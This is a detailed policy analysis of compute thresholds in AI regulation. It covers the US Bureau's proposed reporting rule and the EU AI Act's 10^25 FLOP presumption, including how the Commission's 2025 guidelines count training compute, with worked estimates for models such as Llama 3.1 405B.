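For models, the proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and moved the lower threshold for biological data to a separate survey. It defined training to include fine-tuning, whereas the order had left unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold. But the proposal's threshold applied to a "training run", and the Bureau did not explain whether pre-training and later fine-tuning formed one run or several. A developer might therefore have counted them separately and stayed below the threshold.

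### What the commenters wanted

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that their reports would take 5,000 hours a year in all, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Three technology and business associations called the estimate of hours too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said a report would need work from the teams that run the hardware, test the models and forecast customer demand, as well as from lawyers. The Chamber asked for annual reports, while SIIA (2024), which represents the software and information industry, would have accepted reports every six months, as would CCIA (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2024).

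None of the three objected to 10^20 operations per second or to 300 Gbit/s. Their main question about clusters was whether an owner had to report the same one again every quarter. The operative text covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which suggests a single event, while the order had also covered possession itself. The Bureau partly answered the question in its explanatory notes, which allowed a company with no changes since its last report to confirm that. CCIA asked for much the same arrangement, so the dispute on this point was mostly about whether to put it in the rule itself.

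SIIA and CCIA also wanted companies to measure compute consistently, using principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The principles, which SIIA described as a way to calculate how much compute models require, would have helped with the 10^26 threshold. But a method for counting the operations in a training run does not determine which peak speed to use for a cluster.

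Groups concerned with AI risk asked for more information about the hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, supported quarterly reports and wanted to add clusters to the Bureau's list of topics. MIRI (2024) asked for the type and number of chips in each cluster, the connections between them, the electricity they used and the share of time spent on training. It also wanted to know how an owner would shut a cluster down in an emergency, citing a fire at a French data centre where it took three hours to cut the power. Chaudhry proposed a national registry of large groups of chips, partly because companies resell their old chips when new ones arrive. Chaudhry kept the order's definition, including the requirements for a single data centre and 100 Gbit/s networking, despite doubts about the 10^20 figure.

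A list of chips would have made the missing number format much less important. Officials who know that a cluster contains 75,000 H100s can calculate its speed in any format, whereas a reported total of 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second could come from 75,000 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic or 150,000 using 16-bit. But the owner would still need a clear threshold to know whether to report.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, opposed thresholds based on computing power and wanted the Bureau to use models' performance instead, because a model trained with less compute may be more dangerous than one trained with more. This objection is serious for the 10^26 threshold but weaker for the cluster test, because a cluster has no dangerous abilities to measure until someone trains or runs a model on it.

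### After the revocation

The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Bureau had cited the order, the Defense Production Act, and an earlier order delegating powers under that Act as its authority. The revocation therefore removed the instruction to collect these reports, but not the government's general power to survey industry.

Ansari argues that the order showed that reporting based on computing power is administratively workable, but there is little evidence of this for clusters. The Bureau carried out a mandatory survey in January 2024, but sent it to companies identified as developing powerful models or planning to. A cloud company that owned a large cluster but developed no such models may never have received it, and the quarterly reporting system never began.

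A later draft rule on chip exports, which the Commerce Department has since withdrawn, used a simpler measure, the number of chips. The rule would have allowed faster approval for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Counting chips of a named type avoids the problem of number formats, but officials would have to decide how many of each new chip count as equivalent.

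## The AI Act's Article 51: how 10^25 was chosen and what it triggers

The European Union chose 10^25 in early December 2023, less than six weeks after President Biden signed the American order. Negotiators had been working on the AI Act since 2021, but compute thresholds entered the talks late, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a commentary written shortly after the deal.

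The original proposal regulated AI by its use. A company selling recruitment software would have faced strict rules, while the developer of a general model inside that software would only have had to cooperate with the company. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made this look inadequate, because a single model could serve thousands of products. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add Article 28b, which would have required every developer of a foundation model, large or small, to test it and reduce foreseeable risks.

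By October 2023 negotiators were discussing tiers, with heavier duties for "very capable" models. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper, opposed defining that tier by compute, user numbers or training data. Google argued that two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in safety if only one developer has checked its data and tested the result. It preferred to use benchmarks of what a model can do, and compared these to crash tests for cars. But Google conceded that suitable benchmarks were not yet established, a serious weakness because negotiators hoped to finish the law in December.

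France, Germany and Italy then rejected comprehensive rules for models and asked for a code of conduct instead. The law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes their change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. Negotiators met on 27 November and made no progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

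### From 10^26 to 10^25

Spain, which then chaired the Council of national governments, circulated a compromise the next day. The compromise, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the compute threshold at 10^26, the same as the American one. A model would have been put in the systemic-risk class if it met that threshold or had significant reach, which the draft presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union had access to it.

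By 7 December the compute figure was ten times lower. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing the news site Euractiv, reported a compromise text that used 10^25. The political agreement of 8 December kept that figure. The number of business users became one of several criteria for case-by-case decisions.

It is unclear who proposed the change. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* (2023) reports that the deal on foundation models was close to a compromise the Commission had offered between the Spanish plan and the wishes of the three governments. The lower number may have come from that offer, but the Commission had not published the offer when the commentary on the deal appeared. The Spanish presidency did not explain its choice of 10^26 either. One guess is that it copied the American figure, which was then four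 weeks old.

The change determined whether the compute test covered any existing model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo the non-profit wrote before the final talks, counted no models above 10^26 and two between 10^25 and 10^26 (GPT-4 and probably a model from the start-up Inflection). Another eight, from six companies, were between 10^24 and 10^25.

GPT-4's training compute could therefore explain the European threshold as well as the American one. The highest power of ten below it is 10^25, which suited negotiators who wanted to cover the leading models already in use.

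### The models it was meant to catch

In a set of questions and answers from December 2023, reproduced in EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Commission said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". It considered extra duties for the providers of such models reasonable because nobody yet understood the models' capabilities well enough.

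A Commission official was more cautious at a press briefing on 11 December. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the official confirmed that the threshold was meant to capture the leading models but would not say whether it covered GPT-4 or Gemini. That caution is understandable, since neither model had official compute figures and the only figures for GPT-4 were outside estimates. Companies would have to assess their own models. The official added that lawmakers had not discussed particular models during the final talks.

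Later experts could not determine how the threshold was chosen. In a study for the Commission, Erben and colleagues wrote only that it was "likely established" to match the most advanced models at the time of drafting. They had input from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, so they were well placed to find a fuller official explanation if one existed.

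Some critics thought 10^25 was too high. The Future Society wanted stricter binding rules from 10^24. Hacker (2023), a law professor, asked the Commission in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* to lower the threshold to 10^24, which would have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He argued that these models already posed systemic risks, and that correcting a fault once in the underlying model costs less than correcting it in a thousand products. But he took his count of models and his cost estimates from The Future Society, so his statement adds no independent evidence on either.

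The cost estimates also make the case for a lower threshold look stronger than it is. The Future Society calculated that complying with the Parliament's Article 28b would add 1.34% to a developer's investment in a model at 10^24 and 0.42% at 10^25. But it assumed that the developer buys all its chips and spends about €41 million a year on staff, a figure derived from OpenAI's accounts. Compliance at 10^24 would cost roughly €820,000, more than the $700,000 or so needed to rent the chips at Heim and Koessler's price. For a small company that rents its chips, compliance would add much more than 1.34% to the investment.

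### What the Act presumes

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A systemic risk is one that is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on the model. The impact may come from the model's wide use or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

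Neither definition includes compute, but under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The total is cumulative, so it includes some compute used outside the main training run. The Spanish draft referred simply to the compute used for training.

The definition changes as the leading models improve, but the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. In 2023, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the largest in the world. A model trained with the same compute in 2026 still falls under the presumption, even if many others outperform it, and its provider must persuade the Commission that it does not belong in the class.

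Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is classified as posing systemic risk once it has high-impact capabilities, even if its training compute is below the threshold. But only the compute threshold triggers the provider's duty to notify the Commission, because the Commission has set no other test for notification. Read literally, the rules would require the provider of a model efficient enough to match the most advanced models with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP to assess and reduce its risks, but not to notify anyone. In practice, the Commission would probably have to find such a model and designate it.

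### Notification before training

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model passes 10^25 FLOP or the provider knows that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two weeks begin then, which may be months before the model exists.

A provider that estimates a total below 10^25 FLOP must keep tracking it for as long as it develops the model, including after release. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, as planned, and a year later decides to use another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning for the same model. The total will be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will do the extra training.

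The notice must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The estimate may be less precise than two figures imply, because the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. A provider could therefore report a true value of 2.3 × 10^25 as anything from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25.

Erben and colleagues proposed a fuller first notice that would describe the chips, the length of the run and the basic design of the model, so that officials could check the compute calculation. The provider would send further details after training and again when the model was final. They thought a developer would usually be certain of passing the threshold one to three weeks before pre-training, though the same summary also says the decision on chips comes three to four weeks before. Officials would learn little about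 the risks at either point.

Developers calculate their own training compute, but they must notify the Commission when a model exceeds the threshold. If a provider doesn't, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* is therefore misleading when it describes the reliance on developers' own calculations as a choice about whether to comply.

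### Contesting the presumption

When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. It can try to show that the model does not match the most advanced models, using benchmark results or, before training, forecasts based on smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to supply details of the model's design, data, training methods and expected use of tools.

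In the guidelines, the European Commission says it will ask whether these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It will consider benchmark scores, how far the model exceeds 10^25, and how well compute predicts its abilities. The presumption is therefore easier to rebut for a model slightly above the threshold than for one several times larger, especially once the leading models far exceed both.

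A provider can also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it is safe for some other reason. Safeguards do not count as such a reason, whether they are already installed or only planned. Google's 2023 paper favoured performance tests partly because they would take safety measures into account. The Commission instead treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties that come with classification. This is the sounder approach, because a provider that escaped classification by adding a safeguard would no longer have a duty under these rules to maintain it.

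Sending arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must first send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider is freed from those duties only from the day it learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts are about to change substantially, or if it learns that the Commission relied on seriously incomplete or wrong information.

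The guidelines give no deadline for the decision. A provider's duties begin only when its model meets the legal condition, so a provider that notifies before pre-training may get an answer before then, but it can offer only forecasts. If it waits for test results before making its case, it will probably already have had to comply.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this procedure with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms as "gatekeepers". Microsoft and Apple used a similar right under that law to argue that services such as Bing and iMessage should not be covered. The Digital Services Act offers no such procedure, so a platform that disputes its classification has to go to court.

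### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include:

- the number of parameters and the amount of training data
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
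- test results, autonomy, scalability and access to tools
- the number of business users and other registered users

The presumption about 10,000 business users remains here, but it is weaker. Reaching that number counts as evidence of a high impact on the market, but no longer puts a model in the class without a decision by the Commission.

These criteria can cover models that the compute threshold would miss. On its AI Act help site, the European Commission takes the preliminary view that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Erben and colleagues argue that the compute threshold does not need to be perfect because the Commission can also designate models, although this depends on officials learning about a model that no one had to report.

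A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. The guidelines describe this route only for models designated under the Annex XIII criteria, and include no equivalent for a model that entered the class by passing 10^25 and has since fallen behind.

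| Situation | When the systemic-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Provider notifies and does not contest | From the moment the model meets the legal condition |
| Commission rejects the provider's arguments | From the same moment, with no pause while it decides |
| Commission accepts the provider's arguments | Any duties already in force end when the provider learns of the decision |
| Provider fails to notify and the Commission designates the model | From the moment the model met the condition; a fine is possible |
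| Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | From the moment the provider learns of the decision |

### The power to change the number

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that either the Parliament or the Council can block. The Spanish presidency's draft had used implementing acts, which give national governments more influence, but the presidency expected to make concessions to the Parliament here.

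The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. Better algorithms would justify lowering it, while more efficient hardware would justify raising it if the aim is to cover only the leading models. In December 2023 the Commission said the threshold could move either way, and Erben and colleagues have since recommended raising it to 10^26.

Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. That is a demanding standard for training compute, which the Commission itself called a first proxy, and it gives the Commission a reason to add other tests even if it keeps the threshold at 10^25.

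### From August 2025 to August 2027

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. For that first year, the AI Office offered to help providers comply and promised to treat signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

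Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain. This deadline covers GPT-4 and the first Gemini models, which will be three to five years old by then. The rules may therefore have little effect on the models officials had in mind when they chose the 10^25 threshold.

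Providers send notifications and requests for reassessment through EU SEND, a confidential online platform. In April 2026, the Commission's guidance pages did not name any model that a provider had notified or contested, or that the Commission had designated. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

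## The Commission's 2025 rules for what goes into the count

The EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, which Article 51 does not define. Under Recital 111, the total includes work that is meant to make the model more capable before its release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the use of an AI model to produce training data, known as synthetic data. The European Commission gave a more detailed reading in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines.

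The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It can amend or withdraw them when technology or experience makes this necessary, and has set no date for a review. In May 2026 the publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but describes the same 10^23 criterion, so these later dates are probably mistakes.

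### The general rule and its exceptions

As a general rule, the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The annex gives examples of what to count and what to leave out, because training methods change too quickly for a complete list.

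| Work | In the cumulative count? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes | It contributes to the model's capabilities |
| Generating synthetic data that are not public, including samples the provider discards | Yes | The provider needed every sample in order to select the ones it kept |
| Generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible | No | They may be indistinguishable from other public data |
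| Evaluations and red-team tests | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training a reward model or other auxiliary model | No | None given |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | None given |

Merged and distilled models have rules of their own.

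The general rule is slightly broader than the recital, which covers only work intended to enhance capabilities. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests has a different purpose, but it updates the parameters, so the Commission counts it. The recital also covers only work done before deployment, whereas the Commission tells providers to track the total throughout the model's life. The two are consistent if each updated version has its own deployment, though the Commission does not explain this.

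Erben and colleagues had recommended a similar approach, which would include computation by default if it directly contributes to parameter updates in a deployed model, and allow specific exclusions based on "clear decision criteria". The Commission adopted this structure with a broader default that covers anything that contributes to capabilities. It gave reasons for most of its exclusions but no general test for new cases.

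Erben and colleagues had limited evidence for detailed rules. Of the companies that had built reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods and compute use. The researchers therefore relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies, and wrote that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

### Cases near the edge of the exclusions

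The annex counts the compute used to generate discarded data only if the provider uses other samples from the same batch. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. This follows from the general rule, because the rejected samples helped to identify the good ones, and it applies even if the provider keeps only 1% of the batch. If the provider generates 100 samples in an experiment that fails and uses none of them, it counts nothing. The total therefore depends heavily on whether the provider used anything from a large batch.

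Exploratory research is exempt only if it improves the model through "lessons learnt by humans". Before a large run, developers often train many small models to find good settings, such as how strongly each example should change the parameters. A researcher who studies the results and chooses the settings has learnt a lesson. If software runs the trials and passes the best settings straight to the main run, perhaps no human has learnt anything, so the exemption arguably does not apply.

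The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the draft released for comment in April, excluded all research, prototyping, small test runs and tuning of settings done before the large pre-training run. That rule was clearer and easier to apply, but it would not have excluded similar work done later.

Excluding recomputed activations can lower the total by up to a quarter. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the backward pass needs them again. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so some developers discard them and calculate them a second time. Repeating the entire forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token, making 8 instead of 6. The annex gives no reason for the exclusion, but a good one is that recomputation doesn't change the resulting model.

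The architecture-based formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D, already omits these repeated operations. A hardware-based estimate may include them, depending on how the provider measures utilisation. Suppose a company logs 1.2 × 10^25 operations on its chips, with every activation recomputed. Only six in every eight operations count, so the total under the annex is 9 × 10^24, below the threshold. The company would also have to subtract the operations from any tests it ran on the same chips.

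### Synthetic data

Generating text requires only forward passes, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. If a model with 70 billion parameters writes one trillion tokens, the compute is

C ≈ 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 1.4% of the 10^25 threshold. Training another model of the same size on those tokens would take three times as much compute, because training also includes the backward pass.

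The share grows quickly when the provider discards much of what it generates. If it rejects nine out of ten tokens, it has to generate 10 trillion to keep one trillion, which takes 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Keeping 10 trillion at the same rejection rate takes 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold before training starts. The generator also has to process its instructions, and processing a token takes about as many operations as writing one. If the instructions are four times as long as the output, the compute for one trillion output tokens rises from 1.4 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

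A company that buys private synthetic data may not know which model generated it or how many samples the seller rejected. The AI Office recognised this problem in its consultation paper and proposed to accept reasonable, documented estimates. The final annex drops that passage, but it lets providers use any estimation method and allows a wider margin of error. For one trillion purchased tokens, the compute could be 1.4 × 10^23 or ten times that. The difference is about 14% of a total of 9 × 10^24, which is within the 30% margin, but it would exceed the margin if the company bought ten times as much data.

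The consultation paper had no exception for public data. The European Commission added one because a provider that collects text from the web often cannot tell which pages are AI-generated. That reason does not apply to data the provider generated itself, but the exception covers those too if they are publicly accessible. A company that used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 10^24 for generating private data would have a total of 1.05 × 10^25. If it published the data, the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24, although the model would be the same. The annex does not specify whether the company would have to publish before training. Few companies would give rivals a valuable dataset just to avoid the systemic-risk duties, but one that planned to publish anyway would benefit.

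### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a scoring system grades them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make good answers more likely. The annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but its rule for synthetic data covers these answers because they are training data generated by the model and are usually private. The provider should therefore count the compute used both to generate the answers and to update the parameters.

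Take a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 4 trillion tokens of answers, of which the developer uses 1 trillion for training:

Writing: 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

Updating: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 1.4 × 10^24. A developer that counted only the updates would report less than half of that.

Hardware-based estimates also need care because chips usually run at lower utilisation when generating text than when updating parameters. If chips spend half their time generating text at 10% utilisation and half updating parameters at 40%, the average is 25%. A developer that applied 40% to the whole period would overstate the compute by 60%. The annex allows providers to calculate each period separately and add the results.

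The scoring system is often a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The annex excludes the compute used to train it but does not mention the compute used to run it. If a reward model of the same size read all 4 trillion tokens in the example, it would use another 8 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the total to 2.2 × 10^24. The scores contribute to the capabilities of the model being trained, so the general rule appears to include the compute used to produce them. A provider could argue that the exclusion for auxiliary models covers both training and use, but the wording favours counting the compute used for scoring.

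The exclusion also applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". Some developers have a model grade its own answers, which makes it its own reward model. Although the phrase, read literally, would let these developers leave out the model's own training, the Commission cannot have meant that, since the annex separately requires providers to count anything that directly updates the model's parameters.

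Erben and colleagues saw methods of this kind as a challenge to compute thresholds in general, and pointed to self-play, in which a program improves by competing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned games this way, as did the related Go program AlphaGo Zero, which the paper uses as a case study. Suppose a program examines 1,000 positions before each move and later trains once on that move. Choosing the move takes 1,000 forward passes and the update takes the equivalent of three, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. The Commission's rule for synthetic data would count the compute used to play the games, provided the games were not public.

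According to Erben and colleagues, the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data, self-play and extra computation when a model answers. The annex includes the compute used for the first two in the total. It leaves out the third because that computation takes place after training, when the finished model is answering a user's question. The consultation paper had explicitly excluded techniques that improve a model only while it is in use.

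### Number formats and other approximations

The European Commission counts operations equally in every number format, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training does not change a model's total. But a hardware-based estimate has to use the right peak speed for each format. An H100 that spends half its time training in 16-bit numbers and half in 8-bit has an average peak of about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The AI Office had told providers to calculate such an average when they mixed formats, but the final annex mentions an average only for different types of chip. A provider that used the 16-bit peak speed for the whole run, at the same utilisation, would report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total was 1.2 × 10^25. The true figure is 50% above the reported one, well outside the margin.

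The annex also restricts the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D to some large dense language models. In the consultation paper, P was the number of parameters active in each forward pass, so the formula also worked for mixture-of-experts models. Providers of those models can still multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which should give about the same result.

A footnote on when the formula is accurate enough seems to contain an error. Under it, a model counts as large if it has far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. But the compute needed for attention depends on the width of the network's layers, which is how many numbers each layer holds per token. In a standard language model with layers of width d, attention over n tokens takes about n ÷ (12 × d) as much compute as the work the formula counts. The footnote should therefore compare one twelfth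 of the number of tokens with the width instead of the number of parameters.

For example, a model with 20 layers, each 2,000 wide, has about a billion parameters. It easily passes the footnote's test even for passages of 100,000 tokens, since one twelfth of that length is only about 8,300. Yet attention over passages that long would take about four times as much compute as everything the formula includes. If the developer trained mainly on such passages, the formula would give only a fifth of the true compute. Most pre-training uses much shorter passages, so few providers are likely to underestimate their compute by this much.

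### The 30% margin

The 30% margin is a percentage of the reported estimate. Providers use their best judgement to decide whether their estimate is that accurate, and they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The European Commission explains that precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete.

The consultation paper was stricter. Under it, an approximation was presumed valid if it changed the result by less than 5%. That limit applied to individual shortcuts, so it is not directly comparable with an overall margin of 30%, but it was tight, since the standard formula is about 6% off for Llama 3.1 405B, according to the comparison by Erben and colleagues. Under the consultation paper, providers would also have estimated only pre-training compute before the main run. Under the final guidelines, they estimate the cumulative total at that stage,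 and a wider margin is sensible because they have to forecast synthetic data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Suppose a provider estimates its total at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. With the 30% margin, the true total may lie anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. If every value in that range were equally likely, the chance of exceeding 10^25 would be about 31%.

Under the guidelines, a provider may have to notify once a model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold, but the guidelines do not specify what probability counts as reasonably likely. A provider at 9 × 10^24 probably doesn't have to notify on the estimate alone. But the presumption in the Act depends on the operations actually used, so the margin does not raise the legal threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. If better records later show a total of 1.1 × 10^25, the model is covered, even though the first estimate was acceptable.

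Allowing for a 30% error, a model is under the 10^25 threshold if its estimated compute is below about 7.7 × 10^24, and over it if the estimate is above about 1.43 × 10^25. Between those figures, a provider has good reason to replace assumptions with measurements, or simply to notify the Commission.

Providers could abuse the margin to some extent. A provider that expects 1.1 × 10^25 could report 9 × 10^24 and point out that the difference is within the margin. This would satisfy the literal wording of the accuracy rule, but it would not satisfy the duty to notify once the provider knows that the model will pass 10^25. If the Commission asked for the documents that providers have to keep, they would help it detect this.

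### The separate criterion of 10^23

For models that do not pose systemic risk, the guidelines count only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A small developer therefore does not need to trace the origin of its synthetic data to find out whether its model is general-purpose. The wording is close to what Erben and colleagues recommended for the cumulative count.

For example, a model with 3 billion parameters might be trained on 4 trillion tokens, a quarter of them written by the 70-billion-parameter generator in the earlier example. The parameter updates take 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below 10^23. Adding the 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate the data would bring the total to about 2.1 × 10^23, but the provider counts that compute only when checking the model against 10^25. The boundary is less clear for reinforcement learning, because writing the answers could be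 seen either as contributing directly to the updates or as making data for them.

A model meets the European Commission's criterion if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold depends on how the Commission interprets "a large amount of data" in Recital 98. For a model with a billion parameters, the smallest size the recital mentions, 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens. The original proposal of 10^22 FLOP corresponded to 1.7 trillion, so the change raised the amount of data that counts as large tenfold.

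That view came from a different set of examples. The AI Office had based its proposal on four models:

| Model in the consultation paper | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| A, language | 1.1 billion | 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| B, language | 1 billion | 3 × 10^21 FLOP |
| C, language | 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| D, images | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |

The final annex keeps the two largest examples, relabelled A and B, and replaces the other two with six language models, all above 10^23 FLOP. Half of the eight models now listed took more than about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Removing the smaller examples because they were non-commercial research models is reasonable for a law about products on the market. But Recital 98 refers to the size of a model and its data, not to who trained it, and the resulting threshold depends on current commercial practice. If companies start training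 small models on ten times as much data, the same reasoning would support a threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

Model H, one of the new examples, also looks doubtful. It is a language model with a billion parameters, and its developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the architecture-based formula, that much compute would require about 110 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Either the chips ran at much lower utilisation or the hours included other work. The remaining examples support 10^23 without Model H, but checking the hardware-based estimate against an architecture-based one would have exposed the problem. The consultation paper included both estimates for its Model A, 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP from the architecture and 2.1 × 10^22 from the hardware. Model A was among the examples removed, and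 no model in the final annex has both estimates.

The consultation paper limited its presumption to models that generate text or images, though Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes the condition on outputs as an addition in the final version. The final version added speech and video and narrowed images to those made from text. A chess program or weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not meet the criterion because it produces none of these outputs. The Commission singles out language because it lets models communicate, store knowledge and reason more than any other kind of output does.

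The Commission's examples do not follow the new wording consistently. A model that only sharpens images does not turn text into pictures, so it should fail the criterion. The Commission treats it as meeting the criterion but exempts it as too specialised, which leads to the same outcome. It is less clear whether models that write only computer code are exempt. The consultation paper used one as an example of a model too narrow to be general-purpose. The final guidelines classify code as text and omit the example, so a provider is left to argue about how many distinct tasks programming involves.

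The legal effect is also weaker than in the draft. The consultation paper proposed a rebuttable presumption in both directions, so a model above 10^22 would have counted as general-purpose and a model below it would not, unless evidence showed otherwise. The final text has an "indicative criterion", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as "not an absolute rule". The practical difference may be small, because a model that does not fit the criterion must still be an exception.

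Raising the threshold excluded models trained with between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, whose chip time would cost roughly $7,000 to $70,000 at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed. Many models remained above the new threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models that had used 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have. Outsiders therefore could not tell from public information whether more than a third of these models met the threshold.

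## Counting real models: where the estimates agree and where they do not

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to estimate a model's training compute both from its architecture and from the hardware used to train it. For three language models, two from Meta and one from DeepSeek, most of the necessary figures are public. The two methods agree closely for the largest model and differ tenfold for the smallest. The last column of the table gives the hardware utilisation at which the two estimates would be equal.

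| Model | Chip time | Architecture-based estimate | Hardware-based estimate | Utilisation at which they match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million H100 hours | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 to 4.8 × 10^25, at the 38–43% Meta measured | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 2.664 million H800 hours | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 to 8.6 × 10^24, at the usual 20–60% | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, probably the Commission's Model H | 370,000 H100 hours | 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 6.5 × 10^23, at an assumed 50% | 5% |

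### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained this model on 15.6 trillion tokens, as its Llama Team reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It is a dense model, so all 405 billion parameters count:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total, but probably used the same formula, so its figure does not independently confirm the estimate. Meta had set this total, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as its compute budget before training. It used small trial runs, none above 10^22 FLOP, to predict the best model for that budget. The prediction was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta then built. This is good evidence that a large developer can tell a regulator in advance how much compute it will use.

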